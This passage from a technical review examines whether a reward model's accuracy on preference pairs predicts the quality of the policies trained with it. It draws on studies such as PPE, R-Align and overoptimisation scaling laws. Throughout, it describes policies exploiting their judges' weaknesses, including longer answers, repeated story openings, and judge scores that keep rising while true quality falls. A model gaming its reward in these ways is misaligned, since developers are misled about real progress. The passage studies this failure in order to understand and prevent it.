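| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
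| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| None (the starting policy) | | 1178 | 1168–1187 |

Arena scores come from a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. The 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies means voters would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, although these differences could be due to chance.

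Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 77% between their evaluations and the policies' Arena scores. Of the measures they tried, a judge's accuracy on human votes best predicted those scores. Its ability to rank whole models in the same order as people do was almost useless as a predictor. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as the voters did (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained with it was among the worst.

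### The prediction for a tenth judge

Pairing the accuracies in the table with the Arena scores gives a correlation of 0.71, slightly below the reported 77%, which may refer to a different combination of PPE's measures. The best-fitting line is

$$\hat y = 1190 + 4.1\,(x - 61.4)$$

where $x$ is a judge's accuracy in per cent and $\hat y$ the predicted Arena score of its policy. Each extra point of accuracy goes with about 4 extra Arena points. The 95% prediction interval for a new judge is

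$$\hat y \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

Here $n$ is 9, $s$ is the typical distance of a policy from the line (13.2 Arena points), $\bar x$ is the average accuracy, $S_{xx}$ is the sum of squared deviations from that average (71.5), and $t$ is 2.36 for nine data points. For a judge of average accuracy, the interval extends 33 points either side of the prediction. For a judge with 65% accuracy, which would be the second best in the table, it runs from 1170 to 1241, a range that includes the scores of all nine policies.

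Two judges would have to differ by about 24 points of accuracy to allow a confident prediction of which policy people would prefer. This is the surrogate threshold effect, calculated as for RewardBench 2. The largest difference in the table is 10 points, so none of the 36 possible comparisons would have allowed such a prediction, even though the overall correlation is fairly high.

Noise in the votes explains only a small part of the unexplained variance. The intervals imply a standard error of about 5 points for each Arena score, which accounts for about 8% of the variance between policies. Correcting for it raises R² from 0.50 to 0.54. Each judge trained only one policy, so the experiment didn't measure how much the scores would change if the same judge trained another.

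The correlation also depends heavily on the two Athene judges, which Frick and several co-authors had helped to build. These judges had the highest accuracy and were used to train the two best policies. Among the other seven judges, the correlation falls to 0.28. Higher accuracy may lead to better policies, with only the Athene judges accurate enough to show the effect, or the two judges may share some other useful property.

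### Conditions that favoured agreement

PPE's setup favored judge-human agreement as a predictor because Chatbot Arena supplied the votes used to measure the judges' accuracy, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, and the votes used to score the trained models. If Arena users prefer a certain style, a judge that rewards it gets a higher accuracy and also trains a policy that wins more votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was a weaker predictor before the adjustment, but its correlation with the scores did not fall.

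Length is one such preference. A baseline that favours the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes, more than three of the nine reward models did. Yet one of those three, OffsetBias, trained a policy that scored 22 points above the starting policy. Agreement that comes from favouring longer answers appears to be less useful for training than agreement from other sources, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

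The training method may also have helped. DPO used a fixed set of answers written by the starting policy, so no judge had to score unfamiliar outputs from a policy that was changing in response to its scores. The experiment resembles best-of-N in this respect, and RewardBench 2 found that accuracy also predicted best-of-N quality well. Frick and colleagues warn that methods such as PPO may require different qualities in a judge.

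The PPE paper also found that a judge's weaker categories predicted its policy's score better than its average did. It put accuracies in six categories, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, on a common scale, then summarised each judge by its best category, its worst, and points in between. The correlation peaked at 0.80 near the worst category, compared with 0.77 for the average. The proposed explanation is that a policy can exploit any area in which its judge is weak. That is plausible, but the difference is too small to settle whether weaker categories predict better. PPE also has 12 measures and 12 domains, and with only nine policies some combinations will correlate well by luck.

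RewardBench, which RewardBench 2 replaced, did worse, with higher scores among these nine judges correlating with lower Arena scores. Many of RewardBench's rejected answers contain deliberately introduced errors, which may be unlike the errors a policy makes during training. The nine judges were also chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores. Differences among top scorers on a nearly solved test may mostly reflect how closely developers tuned each judge to that test, and the negative correlation is not evidence about judges with low scores.

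### Equal accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, scoring 74.1% and 74.7% respectively on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes from PPE. These figures alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either judge.

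The researchers used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer from another model, and the policy received a reward of +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost. An answer much longer than the reference also received −1. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving on benchmarks covering science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply.

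Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to "spurious correctness", in which a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that chooses the first answer because of its bullet points agrees with the human label, but a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to use bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

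To measure this, they compared each judge's reasons with a reference explanation of why the preferred answer was better. The spurious correctness rate is

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with unsound reasons}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

and the fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{S-Corr})$$

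On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Their fidelity scores were therefore 44.5% and 30.6%, a difference that their accuracy scores did not show.

The same researchers also trained four judges, two from Qwen3-8B and two from Qwen3-14B. For each model, they trained one judge by rewarding correct verdicts and the other with R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the reasons are also sound. The table shows the HelpSteer3 results and each policy's average score over eight benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 53.9 on those benchmarks.

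| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
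| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | about 54.8 |

Accuracy correlated with the policies' averages at 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE, while fidelity correlated with them at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. Lai and colleagues don't state the last of those averages, but a value near 54.8 reproduces the correlations they report.

### How much the reasons explain

Much of the contrast depends on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy correlates with policy quality at 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE, while fidelity correlates at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92, respectively. Fidelity still has the stronger correlation on all three benchmarks, but six judges are too few to establish that it is the better predictor. RRM-32B also comes from a different research group and has a different training history, so its unsound reasons may not be the only cause of its worse policy.

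The judges' accuracies also cover a narrow range, from 72.9% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3, and a correlation tends to be weak when the predictor barely varies. The experiment applies to developers choosing between similar judges, which is the usual situation, but it isn't evidence that a judge with 60% accuracy would train as good a policy as one with 75%.

Comparing the two judges made from Qwen3-8B is more convincing than either set of correlations. The one trained on reasons was at most 0.6 points more accurate than the other on any of the three benchmarks, but its policy scored 2.1 points higher, which fits the explanation. Other pairs in the table fit it less well. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone made its reasons less sound, but its policy improved slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. Training Qwen3-8B on verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its policy got slightly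 worse.

The judgment of which reasons are sound also depends on Gemini-3-Pro, a language model from Google, which wrote the reference explanations and then checked the judges' reasons against them. For HelpSteer3 it could use comments from human annotators. The other two benchmarks contain only labels, so it had to infer why people had preferred an answer, and a judge with a different but equally good reason would count as spuriously correct. When Gemini-3-Pro itself acted as the judge, its rate of spurious correctness was between 1.6% and 5.6%, the lowest of any model tested. This may be because it is a strong judge, but any model would be expected to have a low rate when its reasons are compared with its own explanations.

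Human annotators checked 53 of Gemini's decisions, all about one judge on HelpSteer3, and largely agreed with them (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This is a useful check on whether Gemini can compare two explanations. It doesn't test the explanations Gemini itself wrote for the other benchmarks, or whether a judge's written reasons determined its verdict.

The average over eight benchmarks also hides changes in opposite directions. Training with the reasons-trained 8B judge raised the policy's score from 26.5 to 59.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational answers, but lowered it from 32.0 to 26.9 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

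### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

If poor reasoning makes a judge unreliable in training, a judge that learns to reason before its verdict might do better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator, called Gold, on pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

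Gold then labelled other story pairs, and the researchers used its labels to train two smaller judges at each of several sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One gave only a verdict and learned by imitating Gold's labels. The other reasoned first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge matched Gold more often on held-out pairs.

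Next, each judge trained policies to write stories using online DPO. In this method, the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and DPO trains the policy on that pair before it writes more. Unlike the judges in PPE, these judges compared outputs from a policy that their own choices kept changing. Gold compared the policies at regular intervals and gave them Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

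In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate, answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
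| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty about Gold's comparisons. Each combination of policy and judge had one training run, so part of any lead could be luck in training.

The reversal is surprising because Gold was the standard for both the judges' accuracy and the policies' quality. In most of the other experiments, an accurate judge might fail because the people who labelled the pairs wanted something different from what the endpoint measured. Here, a judge that agreed with Gold on every pair of stories, including those the policy wrote during training, would have given the same feedback as Gold. The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often on Reddit stories, so they must have lost that advantage on the policy's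 own stories.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal between versions of a single judge. They saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final, more accurate one.

In one run, the 4B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge overoptimised that judge's ratings. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from Gold, which is on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 501. Someone tracking only the judge's ratings would have seen steady progress.

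### Whether Gold can be trusted

Like the winning judges, Gold gives its verdict without reasoning and belongs to the Qwen3 model family. On stories unlike its training data, Gold may show biases that the answer-only judges share and the reasoning judges don't. Its ratings would then reward judges for resembling Gold. Raychev and colleagues mention this possibility but have not tested it.

Another judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It preferred those from the answer-only judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), whereas Gold's ratings for the same settings imply about 60. The second judge also came from the Qwen3 family and used different criteria, so it is no more authoritative than Gold, but the disagreement is large enough to leave the ranking of the two kinds of judge in doubt.

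A high rating also did not guarantee good writing. With the 4B policy and the 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Gold could not detect this repetition because it compared stories for one prompt at a time, but human readers who saw more than a few of the stories would have noticed it.

The experiment shows that a ranking of judges by accuracy on one set of texts can reverse when the judges are instead ranked by how the same evaluator rates the policies they train. It doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, particularly since the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods.

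Large differences in accuracy still mattered. Training a 4B answer-only judge on Gold's labels greatly improved its accuracy and raised the peak rating of the policy trained with it from 476 to 961. Training the reasoning judge raised its policy's peak from 542 to 803, although by step 460 the policy trained with the original, less accurate judge was slightly ahead.

### The accuracy paradox

An earlier experiment suggested that a judge can be too accurate. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They used PPO with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at different points in its training, which gave them judges with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Judges of moderate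 accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks and for all three sizes of policy.

The evidence from Chen and colleagues has two weaknesses. First, they scored the policies with three other reward models whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than those of the best judges in the experiment. A policy could therefore have scored higher because it suited the scoring model's errors. Second, they present the results as surface plots without a correlation or an estimate of the variation between runs, so it is hard to tell whether a peak at moderate accuracy is real or noise.

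They suggest that the most accurate judges had overfitted and that moderately accurate ones gave rewards better suited to the task. But the rewards from the judges that worked best in training followed no common pattern across the three criteria. Compared with rewards from the most accurate judges, they were higher and more variable for relevance, higher and less variable for factuality, and lower and more variable for completeness. An explanation that fits all three would be difficult to use when choosing a new judge. Still, the result agrees with the finding about the 79.2% judge by Raychev and colleagues, who used a much newer model and a different task.

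### Judges of personal preferences

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges can recognise what a particular user wants. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with two answers of good general quality, only one of which meets the user's specific needs. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 outputs per question (best-of-N) and to train with PPO. The policy had half a billion parameters, and a language model scored how well its answers met each user's needs.

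| Judge | Accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The starting policy scored about 0.136. The most accurate judge gave the best result with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate judge came a close second. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call this a strong relationship, and it was stronger than for two other benchmarks of personal preferences. With six judges, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to be due to chance.

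Even the sign of the correlation depends on how it is calculated. An ordinary correlation, which reflects how far apart the accuracies are, is −0.27 for best-of-16 and −0.34 for PPO. A rank correlation counts the 11-point gap between the last two judges in the table the same as the 0.1-point gap between the two smaller Skywork models, so it gives less weight to the inaccurate judge that trained a good policy.

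Ma and colleagues defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand questions in each of three subject areas. That makes the accuracies precise, but it doesn't add any judges, and establishing a relationship between judges and policies requires many of both. The PPO runs also seem to have been unstable. They had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.04 on the arts and 0.02 on society, where the starting policy had scored 0.12 and 0.14. Some of these scores may be due more to problems in the training run than to the judge.

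### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a more encouraging result. They built reward models from four sizes of the same language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose with size:

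| Size of reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0% |
| 14B | 93.2% |
| 32B | 93.6% |
| 72B | 95.2% |

The largest and most accurate reward model, the 72B, trained the best policy by style-adjusted Arena-Hard score. That policy also scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition than the one trained with the 7B model. The policy trained with the 7B model raised its scores partly by writing longer answers, and its training tended to collapse unless the researchers added measures to stabilise it. Training with the 72B model was stable without those measures, and answers stayed at about the same length.

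Size and accuracy rose together here, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In Wang and colleagues' experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always train the best. They suspect that above about 90%, further gains on RewardBench matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the judge.

Raychev and colleagues also found that, with a 4B policy, the 14B answer-only judge did better than the 8B one, which did better than the 4B one, so using a judge much larger than the policy helped. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B.

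Choosing a judge by size instead of accuracy can lead to a worse policy. In PPE, the policy trained with the largest judge, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest Arena score. PPE and Personalized RewardBench both tested the 7B and 20B versions of an InternLM2 judge. In both, the 7B version was more accurate and trained a much better policy.

### Comparing the experiments

Averaging the correlations from these studies would be a mistake, because the studies measure accuracy on different pairs and quality on different scales, and some sets of judges are more varied than others. The studies also use few judges. With nine judges, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.67 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and with six, about 0.81. PPE's correlation only just reaches significance.

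Differences between the studies suggest that agreement is more useful when the judge chooses among outputs from a policy that has not yet changed. This was the setup in PPE and the best-of-N part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy predicted quality well. In most of the experiments where the policy kept producing new outputs for the judge to score, accuracy predicted quality less well, or higher accuracy went with lower quality. The best-of-16 results for personal preferences are an exception to this pattern, though they cover only six judges, too few to support much of a conclusion. No study has tested this difference directly, for instance by using one large set of judges for both offline and online DPO and having the same voters evaluate the resulting models.

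Large differences in accuracy between judges usually predicted the results of training better than small ones did, as in RewardBench 2. When judges were within a few points of each other, accuracy was an unreliable predictor, whichever method the researchers used.

The largest gap in the evidence is in the outcomes measured. Only Frick and colleagues had people assess the trained policies, and they asked which answer people preferred. The other studies used capability benchmarks or scores from another model. No study measured whether training on a more accurate judge made a policy more honest or improved its behavior in audits like those Kutasov and colleagues used. If a developer's goal is honesty or better behavior in audits, the correlations in the table are evidence about a different outcome.

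| Study | Optimisation method | Endpoint | Judges | Relationship between accuracy and endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Offline DPO | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 9 | 0.77 reported; 0.71 for overall accuracy on human votes; negative for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-N | Average of seven benchmarks | 113 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | Average of nine benchmarks | 17 | 0.72; −0.72 without three deliberately bad judges |
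| Lai and colleagues | PPO | Average of eight benchmarks | 7 | 0.22 to 0.38; 0.92 to 0.96 if the reasons must also be sound |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | Ratings by a learned evaluator | 10 | No correlation reported; the less accurate type of judge did better in 7 of 8 settings |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | Scores from a language model | 6 | Rank correlation 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | Scores from a language model | 6 | Rank correlation 0.37 |
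| Wang and colleagues | GRPO | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 4 | No correlation reported; the most accurate judge did best |
| Chen and colleagues | PPO | Scores from three reward models | Several per task | No correlation reported; judges of moderate accuracy did best |

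## Why a more accurate judge can train a worse model

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, but training pushes the policy towards the outputs that the judge scores highest. A judge can be right about most pairs but wrong about those outputs. It can also rank all outputs correctly but score them so similarly that the policy hardly learns. These problems look different in the judge's scores and in an audit of the policy, so a developer can often tell which one has occurred.

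### Picking the highest score

Suppose a judge's score $s$ is an output's true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. A high score is then evidence that the output is good, but also that the judge has overrated it. The covariance of $q$ and $s$ is simply the variance of quality, so the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

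$$E[q\mid s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}\,s=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

and the rest of the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe the simplest way in which optimising an imperfect measure disappoints.

Suppose quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1. In best-of-16, the highest score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error, even though the judge's errors average zero over all outputs. A judge that made no errors would pick outputs with an average quality of 1.77.

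In this model, accuracy on random pairs is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(\sigma_q/\sigma_e)$, so it determines how much of a high score is real.

| Accuracy | Share of a high score that is real quality | Average quality of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 21% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 85% | 79% | 1.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 |

Selecting on this kind of error makes the real gains smaller than the gains in the judge's scores, but quality still rises with $N$, and a more accurate judge always picks better outputs. If people rescore the winning outputs, their ratings will be lower than the judge's but will still improve as $N$ grows.

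The result depends on the judge not making rare, extreme errors. If a judge wildly overrates one output in 1,000, its accuracy barely changes, because only 0.2% of pairs contain such an output. But best-of-n returns an overrated output whenever it samples one, which happens on 1.6% of prompts at n = 16 and on 63% at n = 1,000.

### Judges trained on flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a judge's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it when the true standard is known. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading answers.) They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect judges, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared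 the quality gained by optimising against the judge with the quality gained by optimising against the standard.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but judges with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The conditions were also favourable for accuracy as a predictor, because the judges shared a base model and differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments would be.

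The choice of test answers changed how well accuracy predicted the results. Accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on the original benchmark answers (0.65 against 0.61), but it predicted best-of-N results less well (0.64 against 0.75). The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when measured on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, it predicted them best on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further, so the judge has to distinguish between good answers.

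Wen and colleagues also found that labelling five answers per prompt instead of two made accuracy a slightly better predictor, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Testing the judge on reworded prompts made accuracy a worse predictor for PPO but had less effect for best-of-N.

Some judges' results did not fit the model of independent, normally distributed errors. With one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell, however strong the optimisation. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the judges, a decline that independent errors cannot produce. Some of these judges were about as accurate as those in the first case.

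### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues had measured this decline two years earlier. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human annotators, to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimised policies against those judges. As their measure of true quality, they tracked the large model's score of the policies' outputs, called the gold score.

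They defined the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, so $d$ is about 1.4 for $N=16$ and 2.4 for $N=1{,}000$. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much quality the optimisation gains at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using results up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$.

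An invented judge with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ gives a gold score of 0.90 at $N=16$, a peak of 1.00 near $N=147$ and 0.66 at $N=60{,}000$, while the judge's own score rises throughout. A second judge with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$ gives lower gold scores than the first for $N$ below about 15 and higher ones above it. Which judge is better depends on how hard the developer optimises, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

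A developer has to audit several checkpoints from the same run to recognise overoptimisation, in which the judge's score rises at every checkpoint but the audit result peaks and then falls. A developer who audits only the last checkpoint might find a surrogate paradox but miss an earlier checkpoint that was better than the starting policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. These methods train without a separate judge, so overoptimisation doesn't require one.

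Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. With few comparisons, allowing the policy to move further brings no more benefit, so $K$ should grow in line with $\ln M$. They tested the effect of $M$ by training judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely (R² of 0.95 to 0.99), though $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well.

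Under this rule, adding labels soon brings little benefit. If the peak is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 40%, and doubling the 300,000 adds less than 3%. The experiments used best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet checked the rule by training policies or with human labels.

### When training changes the outputs

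Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, and a judge always rates the longer answer higher. The judge ranks every pair correctly while the policy writes 100 to 250 words, but ranks every pair incorrectly once training pushes the answers past 300.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even with unlimited training data from the starting policy. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best on the starting policy's outputs. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would be better.

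They propose retraining the judge during the run using the old labels, but with more weight on pairs that the current policy $\pi$ is likely to produce:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If both outputs in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair counts 100 times as much. In experiments on summarisation and chatbot answers, this weighting trained better policies than standard PPO or DPO, without any new labels. But if the policy has changed a lot, a few pairs can dominate the retraining. Weighting also can't teach the judge that answers over 300 words are too long if none of the labelled answers are that long.

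For the same reason, testing a judge on the starting policy's outputs is only a partial safeguard. This may explain why Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from using that policy's answers, and why PPO results were better predicted by tests on very good answers, which resemble what the policy will write later. The clearest sign of a shift is that the judge's accuracy falls on newly labelled outputs from later checkpoints but stays the same on the original set.

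### Accurate but flat rewards

A judge with perfect accuracy on every possible output would avoid the problems described so far, but Razin and colleagues prove that even such a judge can be ineffective for training. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely when its score is above the average for the policy's outputs, so if the scores are nearly equal, the policy hardly changes.

Consider a policy that gives a good answer with probability $p$ and a bad one otherwise. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of the good answer, the slope that drives learning is

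$$\frac{d}{d\theta}E[r]=p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})$$

With $p=0.5$, a judge that scores the answers 0.9 and 0.1 gives a slope of 0.2, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 gives a slope of 0.0025. Both judges are 100% accurate, but the policy initially learns 80 times more slowly from the second.

Razin and colleagues measure flatness by the reward variance $V$, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's outputs for a prompt, averaged over prompts. They prove that as $V$ shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. Scaling up all the scores would increase the variance but weaken the KL penalty relative to the scores. Scaling also wouldn't help much if the judge's scores differed widely only between outputs that the policy never produces.

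The same judge can therefore give nearly identical scores to all of one policy's answers but varied scores to another's. If a judge gives high scores to only one kind of good answer, its scores can improve a policy that sometimes writes such answers, but they offer almost no guidance to one that never does. This may explain the effect of lineage in RewardBench 2.

The researchers tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model as the true standard. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat judge by shrinking the differences between the true standard's scores. All scores in the table are on the same overall scale.

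| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flat judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did. In the first few passes through the data, one imperfect judge even improved it more than the true standard did. Across the six judges other than the standard, the policy's true improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

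The negative correlation with accuracy on the policy's own outputs comes largely from the flat judge. The five trained judges rank in the same order by that accuracy as by reward variance, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment shows that flatness can outweigh accuracy, but not how often this happens with the judges developers use.

A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance in its scores for every policy. Training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true improvement.

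A flat reward mainly slows training. Policies trained on the imperfect judges stopped improving sooner, and with enough training their true quality could fall. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so flatness doesn't affect it and a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice there. If the judge's score and the audit result both barely change during training, the reward may be flat, whereas in overoptimisation the judge's score keeps rising.

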